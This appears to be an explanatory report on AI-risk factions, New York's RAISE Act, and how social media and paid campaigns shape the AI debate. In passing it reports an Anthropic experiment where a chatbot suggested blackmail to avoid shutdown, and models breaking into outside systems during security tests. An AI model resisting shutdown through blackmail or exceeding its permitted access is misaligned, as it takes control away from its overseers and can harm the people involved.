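# Online argument about AI risk and influence over AI policy

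## Who argues about AI risk, and who makes AI policy?

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, technical standards and government decisions that govern how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Small circles argued about it for decades, and a much wider public joined in after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the argument is about risk. Some risks, such as discrimination by automated systems, are already here. Others lie ahead, and the gravest is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the argument takes place on social media, between a few camps with recognisable names. The rules are made in legislatures, governors' offices and agencies, often by people who don't take part in the online argument.

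### The camps

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and rejects the common account of two sides, one afraid of AI and one impatient for it. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, a US organisation, gives a more detailed account in *The AI factions* (2026), which sorts the people who shape American AI politics into six groups: AI Safety, AI Ethics, the Tech Right, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists.

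The AI safety community consists of researchers, organisations and funders who worry mainly about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Gage says they want binding rules now for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and want both US parties to treat the issue as their own. Nobody formally joins the community, and Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to it with being a progressive or a conservative, because people count as members if they share certain fears. The AI ethics community works on harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her.

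Accelerationists want companies to develop AI quickly and with little regulation. The group Gage calls the Tech Right is roughly their political wing plus the investors who fund it, most prominently Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z. They believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects dominant companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws (preemption). Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the movement to late 2022 and BasedBeffJezos, a then-anonymous Twitter account whose owner preached "effective accelerationism" as a way of following the thermodynamic will of the universe. Investors adopted milder versions, and when Silicon Valley shifted towards Donald Trump, it brought the hostility to regulation with it.

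Two populist groups at opposite ends of politics distrust the AI companies. The AI Populists, on the left, draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. In an earlier edition of *The AI Factions*, Gage distinguishes them from everybody else because they start from who has power rather than from what AI is. Many of them campaign to stop data centres being built, partly as leverage for wider rules. MAGA Populists, such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon, belong to Trump's base and fear for jobs, children, and family and religious life. The two groups can end up as allies. Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out the moratorium in July 2025.

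The Pragmatists are policy specialists. According to Gage, they shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. People who follow the argument only online may never have heard of them.

Frontier developers have no faction of their own on this map, and they disagree with each other too much to be usefully grouped as one. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) collects rival plans that the heads of four technology companies published within two weeks in July 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body to test models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that spreading powerful AI widely is itself the safeguard. Companies can also be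 split internally. By Gage's account, OpenAI's president helps fund the Tech Right's election campaigns, while some of the company's staff fund the safety side's.

Other organisations are just as hard to place. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, as an ally of the Tech Right. But *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, places one of the group's advisers among the sceptics and quotes him or her comparing AI to a runaway train. The magazine divides the right into three camps. The biggest, which includes most elected Republicans, is a business-friendly middle with weak convictions about AI. This camp fits none of Gage's labels well, but it probably matters more than either of the louder wings for predicting a vote in Congress.

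Individuals mix views as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of shutting down AI development, spent the late 1990s urging people to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. Some safety staff at Anthropic have written openly about doubting whether they should work at a frontier company at all. Leicht suggests in *The Devil You Know* that safety advocates are the most pro-technology of the Tech Right's opponents, although neither side tends to sound that way when they argue.

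Some of these differences are hard to see because the groups use the same words. "Safety" means preventing extinction to the safety community, preventing discrimination to the ethics community and protecting children to the MAGA base, as Gage points out. The Tech Right often sees talk of safety as a cover for regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that serves private interests against the public interest. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

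### How AI ethics and AI safety fell out

The two research communities developed separately. Justen begins the history of AI safety around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists on which the teenage Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His worry spread through LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning, and into effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Effective altruists had started with global poverty, but as many of them came to give more weight to people not yet born, they made preventing extinction a higher priority. In 2016 the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made advanced AI an official area for grants. The ethics community formed in the same decade out of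 research on fairness, and grew after findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in prison-sentencing tools. Justen's employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, which puts him close to the safety side, though he writes bluntly about its feuds.

The dispute reached a wide audience in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics researchers objected that the signatories were putting speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

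Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list the criticisms that the AI ethics and AI safety camps make of each other. Critics from the ethics side say that safety researchers believe the industry's hype, assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and come mostly from a narrow group of well-off, highly educated white men, who will be the last to suffer AI's ordinary harms. They also say that talk of extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some trace the safety camp's programme to eugenics. Safety researchers reply that their critics insult them instead of arguing, and that fixing only present harms might be futile if a catastrophe is coming. They answer the eugenics charge by saying that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people advocating it believe.

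A disagreement about facts underlies the insults. Bristow and colleagues trace it to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers expect such systems to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. A person's view on this determines many of their other views, including where money should go and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Axios has since reported that, by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that advanced models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Those break-ins are hard to reconcile with a negligible chance, though a break-in during a test is far from a system that nobody can switch off.

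Safety researchers and ethics researchers also differ in what they value, so more evidence would not end their quarrel. Safety researchers lean towards utilitarianism and count the interests of future generations along with everyone else's. Ethics researchers give priority to the people who bear the worst burdens today. But Bristow and colleagues find that both groups distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same policy proposals.

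Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, add the accelerationists and compare one manifesto-style text from each of the three camps. They criticize all three for treating the technology's course as fixed, which leaves little room for ordinary regulation. This criticism fits the ethics text badly, because on their own reading DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents AI as something communities may reshape or refuse. Comparing manifestos also captures each position in its purest form, which few people hold.

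### The venues

In the United States, Congress can pass national laws, which may preempt state laws. The president directs the executive branch. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order drew a backlash from Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, The Daily Signal reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct government lawyers to challenge one or threaten to withhold federal money, and Trump's did both. Agencies turn statutes into detailed rules and enforce them. States also pass their own laws, including laws on frontier AI in California and New York.

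In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend them and must agree on one text. The EU's AI Act went through that procedure. Outsiders can comment along the way. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bakiner of 302 papers that responded to the draft Act. Much of the detail then falls to standards bodies, committees of technical experts that few people outside the field know exist. These experts, many from industry, spell out what a general word such as "robust" requires of an engineer. A company that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover.

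### One bill, from proposal to enforcement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has been through most of the stages of policymaking, some public and some private. The most public is agenda-setting, when lawmakers come to feel they must act on a problem. The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted attention. In a statement on the New York State Senate's website, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes likened AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts. The statement added that many companies had promised safety plans but that no law required them to keep those promises.

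Influence over the bill's drafting is harder to trace. New York adds a letter to a bill's number for each revised version, so the B in the Senate number, S6953B, shows that the sponsors changed the text twice. Anyone can compare the versions, but they don't show who asked for the changes. The text that the Senate passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. These companies would have to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents, and they could not release an unsafe model.

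In New York, the governor then gets another chance to change a bill. By long-standing agreement, the legislature holds the bill back until the governor asks for it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul took until December with the RAISE Act. She can also offer to sign a bill if the legislature agrees to pass changes afterwards, called "chapter amendments". These range from technical corrections to significant dilution, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

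Hochul's opening offer replaced the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, California's weaker law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). After a stalemate, lawmakers won back parts of their bill. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Safety plans would have to explain how a developer will "handle" risks, rather than "approach" them, as in Hochul's draft. The lawmakers lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on computing costs. The heaviest duties now fall on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few sales is exempt from them. Outsiders could read the resulting text and whatever the participants chose to tell reporters. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the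 amendments on 27 March 2026.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under it, according to the law firm DWT in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, so a very small staff will at first decide much of what the law means in practice.

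Each large developer will publish its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Every three months, it will also send the office a summary, not released to the public, of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Incident reports also go to the office, which from 2028 will summarise them, without names, for the governor and legislative leaders.

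New York's RAISE Act may look different by then. In November 2026, before the first version had taken effect, StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a successor with independent audits and possible limits on companies' computing resources. Federal lawyers may also challenge the original, which DWT thinks could be a prime target.

### Visibility, opinion, access and influence

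Visibility is how often people come across a group and its message, in a feed or in the news. Opinion is what people think, whether or not they say it in public, and a group has opinion on its side when many people agree with it. Access is the opportunity to put a case to policymakers, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. Influence is how much a group's efforts change a policy from what it would otherwise have been.

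It is easy to misjudge how much AI companies influenced New York's law. California had changed SB 53 significantly at the behest of AI developers, Route Fifty reports, and Governor Hochul then offered New York almost the same text. Gounardes accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws. But Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she may have wanted to match another state's rules whoever wrote them. Trump's order against state AI laws, issued eight days before she signed, is another possible influence. To know how much the companies achieved, one would have to know what she would have signed if they had not spoken up. Researchers have ways of estimating that, but the statute alone is not enough.

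Groups seek influence through inside lobbying, which is direct contact with policymakers, and outside lobbying, which is pressure on them through the media, campaigns and the public. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs used outside lobbying when they signed a public petition asking the US government to build international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to outpace human control. The petition was only part of the effort, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also lobbied from the inside by talking with the White House about such tools. He told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition.

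A hypothetical case shows how visibility, opinion, access and influence differ. A state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI companies report accidents. Commentators attack it in videos that millions of people watch, but hardly anyone in the state agrees with them, no legislator will meet them, and the bill doesn't change. They have only visibility. Parents across the state want a much stricter bill, but they post nothing, belong to no organisation and never reach legislators, so they have only opinion. A little-known trade association with few sympathisers has only access, because it gets three meetings with the committee chair, who changes nothing. The only people with influence are two retired engineers who have never met a legislator. Some years earlier they wrote a report that almost nobody read, with a definition of "accident" that the public has no view on. A legislative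 aide copies that definition into the bill in place of a narrower one, and the resulting law covers twice as many incidents.

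## What does the argument about AI look like on different social media platforms?

The online argument about AI differs by platform. People who follow well-connected accounts on X will see debates about whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, while people scrolling through TikTok are more likely to see AI-generated animals dancing or tips on using a chatbot to find work. Researchers have sampled several of these conversations, and their findings depend a good deal on how they chose their samples.

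### X and other places where insiders talk

Two fellows in a research programme on AI and human reasoning made an exploratory map of the people who argue about AI on X. One of them began with about 50 accounts he judged to be serious about the subject. He looked up whom those accounts followed, then whom the new accounts followed, and so on. Each account got an authority score similar to Google's PageRank for web pages, in which a follow counts for more if it comes from an account with a high score. An AI model estimated how much of each person's output was about AI from up to 1,000 of their posts. He put organisations on a separate list and left out anybody with more than 300,000 followers, whom he considered too generally popular to be informative.

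He collected about 400,000 posts written since March 2023 by the top 740 or so accounts. A model summarised each person's views, and he sorted the summaries into five clusters. The "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" expects AI at or above human level within five to ten years and thinks good engineering and strong institutions can handle the danger. The "High P(doom)ers" expect superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments agree to stop its development (P(doom) is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe). "Frontier Capability Maximizers" want to build superintelligence quickly and fix safety problems along the way. "Open Source Democratizers" fear that a few closed labs will control AI. "Paradigm Skeptics" doubt that language models will ever reach general intelligence, and would rather talk about bias, labour and the environment.

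Gage, by comparison, describes six factions in American AI politics. Neither her left-wing nor her right-wing populists have a cluster here, and the AI ethics community's concerns appear only as part of the sceptics' case.

The method more or less guarantees this. People follow those they already take seriously, so if the first 50 accounts belong to people who have argued about superintelligence for years, most of the accounts they lead to will too. The scoring then favours whoever the existing members follow. A nurse with 50,000 followers who posts every week about AI in hospitals would stay off the map if nobody on it followed her. The cap on followers also removes the celebrities and politicians from whom many people hear about AI. These choices suited the mapper's purpose, since he was looking for good sources and himself called his subject an in-group. His map is a fair guide to whom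 insiders listen to, but it can't show how common any of the five views is, even on X.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a broader sample from the same platform, then called Twitter. They searched for words such as "chatbot", "bot" and "autonomous vehicle" and gathered 1.39 million posts by Verified accounts, regardless of who followed them. For most of the period Twitter verified mainly public figures, journalists and organisations, so the sample still favours people who already had an audience. They accept that the posts don't represent social media as a whole, though unverified accounts gave similar results with more noise. Drawing also on newspaper articles and 57 interviews with AI professionals, they describe three broad disputes, over how developers make AI work, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow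 development down, which is what most people think of as the AI debate. The posts run from January 2018 to 20 April 2023, only weeks after the letter calling for a pause, because Twitter ended the researchers' access to its data later that year. As a result, the biggest sample of the platform misses most of the argument since ChatGPT.

Discussion among insiders also changes, sometimes faster than its reputation. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety community formed, researchers classified 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They separated abstract dangers, such as a superintelligence that turns all matter into paperclips, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. Attention to tangible dangers grew after ChatGPT came out and grew a little more after GPT-4. Most people who posted wrote about both kinds,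 so the forum had not split into practical and philosophical camps.

Long podcasts give insiders a much bigger audience. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. Existential risk was among the most frequent and most polarised topics. Guests reached 209 conclusions about it (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral), compared with 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. These numbers depend on whom Fridman invites and what he asks, but they suggest that a regular listener would see existential risk as the main question about AI and experts as fairly evenly divided on it.

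The guests rarely disagreed about present facts. Koçak and colleagues compared two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Bristow and colleagues likewise found that the dispute between the ethics and safety camps rests heavily on a forecast.

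### Bluesky and Truth Social

The second fellow wanted to know how people outside the AI safety world talk about AI, so he chose Bluesky to represent the political left and Truth Social to represent the right. He estimates that each has around two million daily users, and each attracted people who left Twitter for political reasons. These similarities make the platforms convenient to compare, but their users don't represent ordinary Democrats and Republicans well, most of whom never cared enough about Twitter's politics to move.

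The pair downloaded about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social and filtered out those that weren't really about AI. GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per platform. Software grouped similar claims together, and the fellow kept 30 topics that came up often on both platforms. Within those topics, GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. These totals are less informative than they look because some points repeat each other, GPT-5 sometimes treated jokes or sarcasm as sincere, and the 30 topics cover only 3,460 of the 20,000 posts. The selection also excluded anything that was discussed on one platform and ignored on the other.

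The headline result in the write-up was that 64% of the claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15% on Truth Social. A reader who checked the accompanying chart thought both numbers belonged to Bluesky, with 64% of its claims *somewhat* negative and 15% very negative. On that reading, Truth Social, not Bluesky, had the larger share of very negative claims. One of the fellows called it a good catch and promised to tell his colleague.

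The authors also conceded that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory", that it wasn't rigorous enough for firm conclusions, and that the Truth Social data weren't very good. They stood by one finding, that Bluesky posts showed almost no enthusiasm for AI. The fellow who ran the comparison had also searched the posts by hand and struggled to find any that plainly described AI as a force for good. That observation is the part most worth keeping because it doesn't depend on the disputed chart.

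### TikTok and YouTube

*Memes > Doom* (June 2026), by Stanford political economist Andy Hall, examines what people see about AI when they aren't looking for an argument. Hall searched TikTok and YouTube for keywords that suggest a positive or negative feeling about AI, and collected roughly 25,000 videos posted in 2026, with over two billion views in total. Software transcribed the videos, and two AI models classified them, first by relevance and stance, then with a stricter check, and finally by topic. Hall set the cut-offs by comparing the models' answers with samples that people had checked, and he weighted each topic by views.

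Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. Hall calls the two groups adopters and resisters, because after watching many of the videos he thought "positive" and "negative" too crude. The main topics on each side, as shares of that side's views, were:

| Adopters | Share | Resisters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
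| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Hardly any of this resembles the debate on X. The accelerationists' promise of abundance and scientific discovery rarely appears, and the typical adopter shows off a silly animation or explains how to get out of debt with ChatGPT's help. The most organised resisters are artists and their supporters, who say that AI companies steal creative work. They share hashtags such as #noAI, encourage one another to commission human artists, and coordinate requests to take down AI content. Videos about job losses are often personal ("IM BEING REPLACED BY AI"), and on TikTok they deal more with manual and service jobs than with the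 office work that AI companies warn about.

Jobs also get more attention than extinction here, the reverse of the Fridman podcast. Videos about existential risk often draw on the conversation among insiders. Many of the most popular are clips of well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of catastrophe, or summaries of their views. Others come from less prominent sources, including one that warns AI "can be very demonic".

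The small share for data centres may not reflect their political importance. At the end of August 2026, about two months after Hall published, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) described the backlash against data centres as becoming a defining issue of the midterm elections. A dispute over a building site can draw a crowd to a county meeting and decide a local vote even if no video about it becomes popular.

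Hall's ratio requires more caution than his list of topics, partly because it depends on the search terms. If more of the keywords were ones that enthusiasts use, the sample would lean towards enthusiasm before any model classified the videos. The keywords can also match videos from outside the United States, though Hall writes about what Americans experience.

People can use AI without supporting it. One of Hall's readers objected that counting AI-made memes as positive confuses a video's form with its content. The models worked from transcripts, and a video of dancing pandas has hardly any opinion in it to classify. If the three-to-one ratio applies to views as well as to the number of videos, excluding memes and effects lowers it to about 1.7 to one. Excluding creative tools as well lowers it to roughly 1.3 to one, and most of what remains is people getting practical help.

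Another reader pointed out that Hall measured what creators posted, not how audiences reacted. A video with two million views counts as adoption even if the comments are full of people calling it slop. Platforms push some videos at people who never asked for them, and some viewers watch videos because they hate them. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how the public discusses AI in health, cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that people disliked AI-generated art on TikTok, partly because it looked unsettling and partly because they thought it unfairly copied artists' work. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), an analysis of AI videos, found that creative and entertaining uses of AI were associated with more views, likes and comments, while controversial subjects such as AI art drew significant numbers of comments. Weighting by views therefore favours entertainment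 and leaves out the arguments in the comments.

The figure for existential risk is fragile for a different reason. Resisters account for a quarter of the views, and existential risk for 8% of that quarter, which is 2% of the total, or about 40 million views. That's few enough that a handful of popular channels could shift the figure. One video on Drew Spartz's YouTube channel Species, which covers AI safety, has had 10 million views. If the keywords missed four videos that popular, the true figure would be double. Even then, existential risk would be a small part of what people watch about AI on these two platforms, and Hall's broader point would still hold.

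Hall says outright that the ratio doesn't mean sentiment about AI is positive in general, and he grants that social media overrepresents people who are always online. He argues that opinion about AI is still forming, so what people see now is an early sign of what they may later tell pollsters. It could be, but the polls and the videos can also both be right already. A woman who uses ChatGPT to rewrite her CV may also fear that AI will take her next job and want the government to act. On TikTok she would probably count as an adopter, but she would tell a pollster who asked that AI worries her.

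### Safety groups that pay creators

Some of what people see about AI on social media is paid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how AI safety organisations turned to popular video after spending years, and hundreds of millions of dollars, trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments. By then the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, had funded 30 projects through a programme for online creators, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

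Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* invites creators who already have a following to apply for funding, and is especially interested in those who would work AI safety into their regular output. Creators must disclose the funding in a way that suits their platform. Since September 2026 the programme has given priority to videos about AI companies' "race-to-replace" people, about incidents and growing harms, and about losing control of advanced systems. The institute therefore influences what the videos cover as well as who makes them. It also funds work outside social media. Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records a recommended grant of $250,000 to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

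The experience of ControlAI, a British group, shows why organisations prefer paying established creators to building their own audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million. An episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. SciShow's Hank Green takes the group's worries seriously, but says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A researcher who classified that episode would learn what viewers had watched, but would be wrong to count Green among those who think AI would kill us.

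Other money goes into training creators. The Frame Fellowship brought 11 creators, chosen from more than 150 applicants, to the San Francisco area for eight weeks early in 2026. It required 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post by the organisers, the fellows made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views. That averages about 27,000 views each, which is respectable but far below Spartz's 10 million. A second group followed for ten weeks from September to November, as *Meet the Fellows* announced.

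Some of this content is about topics other than extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the first fellows, posts on TikTok mainly about work and jobs, to an audience that is about 70% women. A funder worried about existential risk can therefore end up paying for videos about employment, and viewers might never connect those videos with existential risk.

A video's presentation seems to matter at least as much as the money behind it. Spartz's hit was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but took off after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It is much less clear whether watching such videos changes anyone's mind. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, a 2025 attempt to compare such channels by what funders get for their money,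 criticizes AI safety projects for rarely including a cost-effectiveness calculation.

### Industry money and hidden sponsors

On the other side, the best-documented payer is Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). Build American AI runs advertisements for the industry's legislative aims, above all federal rules in place of state ones, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported when the group started.

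By February 2026 the group was also claiming popular support. In Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), it described "grassroots advocates" who were calling congressional offices and signing petitions. Most of the names seem to have come from Google and Meta ads, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. The group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the ads, little more than a dollar a name, and they asked people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details. The people are presumably real, and some may care a great deal, but signing up through an ad is weak evidence of a movement.

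Payments to individual influencers are harder to trace. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, so it isn't neutral, but it lays out its evidence and readers can check the steps.

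Dowdell started with influencers' shortened links, which went through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, with a code for the creator and the campaign, before reaching the article. Many ended on pages whose web addresses gave "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend is a right-wing influencer marketing firm. In an archived copy of its terms, the firm promises creators a fee for each "conversion", which can be a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" through the firm. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns concerned it.

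The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke", and that the Trump administration is right about China and chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Most of the posts had no indication that anyone had paid for them.

There is good evidence that influencers were paid this way, but weaker evidence about who paid them. One post was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, which suggests but doesn't prove that the group was a client. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but Nvidia may have had no part in commissioning them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Radauskas (2026) covered the story for the technology site Cybernews in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI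 critics*, and the site's summary kept the word "allegedly". The clients can't all have wanted the same thing, since Urban Legend's influencers attacked OpenAI while one of them advertised for a group connected to OpenAI's president.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published a few days earlier, traced thousands of posts promoting Nvidia and attacking export controls to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Fake accounts distort the picture of public opinion more than paid influencers do, because influencers at least have followers who chose to listen. The posts were useful to Nvidia, but here too that doesn't prove Nvidia ordered them.

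The published evidence suggests that the safety side is more open about its payments than the other side. The Future of Life Institute names itself as the funder and requires disclosure, while outsiders had to reconstruct the Urban Legend campaigns from web addresses. People scrolling through a feed can't easily see either arrangement. Hall sorted his videos by stance and topic, not by who had paid for them, and the map of X excluded organisations but could not exclude people paid by them.

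A search for posts about AI would miss some of the industry's spending, because some of the posts it funds don't mention AI. Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns before the November 2026 midterms. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes one ad for a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another for a Texas Republican it called a "MAGA warrior". Viewers could easily have missed the connection to AI in either ad.

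Because some hidden campaigns are real, people find it easier to imagine others. Many wealthy technology investors believe a theory that China pays local activists to oppose data centres. On the podcast *All-In*, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as if there "might be a CCP-funded campaign", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the idea has spread despite a lack of evidence, and that investors have named suspects but couldn't link them directly to China. There is some Chinese influence on American discussion of AI infrastructure, but nobody has produced evidence about the local activists comparable to Dowdell's trail of links.

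## Why can social media misrepresent public opinion?

Social media would be a poor guide to public opinion even if nobody paid for posts and every account belonged to a real person who meant what they wrote. Many people never join a given platform, most who do rarely post about politics, software selects which posts users see, and readers have to guess how many people hold the views they come across. Each of these factors can distort readers' impression of public opinion, sometimes in opposite directions.

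### Who joins and who posts

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 84% of American adults use YouTube and 71% use Facebook, but only 37% use TikTok, and about one in ten or fewer use Bluesky or Truth Social. Only 10% visit X every day, so most adults don't see arguments there firsthand. A platform's users also differ from the rest of the public. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of adults with no education beyond high school. A platform's membership can also change quickly. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X, but two years later 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did.

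Barath (2023), in *Study cautions that opinions drawn from social media are skewed*, distinguishes this selection bias from participation bias, which arises because some users post far more than others. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) measured both. Researchers collected 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 survey respondents with public accounts wrote between June 2018 and June 2019, and used a machine-learning model to identify those that mentioned national politics. Just 6% of these users wrote 73% of the political tweets. A user needed only ten tweets in the year, at least a quarter of them political, to be in that 6%. Hughes (2019) reported in *A small group of prolific users account for a majority* that the median user never tweeted about national politics.

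Because the same people had answered a survey, Pew could compare the opinions of the public, of Twitter users and of the people behind the political tweets. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the other two:

| View of President Trump | US public | Twitter users | Tweets on national politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |
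| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 3% |

Trump's strong critics joined Twitter in greater numbers than other people and posted more. Few of his strong supporters used the platform, but they posted so much that their share of the political tweets came close to their share of the public. People without strong feelings about him wrote almost none of the political tweets. Someone who judged public opinion by these tweets would have overestimated the critics' lead and, more seriously, the share of people who felt strongly about him at all.

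A view's share of posts can be much larger than the share of users who hold it. In Pew's figures, 6% of users write 73% of posts. If 60% of these prolific posters hold a view, but only 20% of other users do, about 49% of posts will favour it (0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.20), even though only about 22% of users hold it (0.06 × 0.60 + 0.94 × 0.20). This assumes that people post in line with their views, and that within each group those who hold the view post as often as those who don't.

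Concentrated posting distorts the feed only when prolific posters and other users differ in how much they support a view. If 20% of both groups held the view, it would fill 20% of posts and the feed would be accurate. With Pew's figures, the gap between a view's share of posts and its share of users is 0.67 (0.73 minus 0.06) times the difference in support between the two groups. This gap can also make a view look less popular than it is. If 10% of prolific posters and 40% of everyone else hold a view, 38% of users hold it, but it appears in only 18% of posts.

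### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

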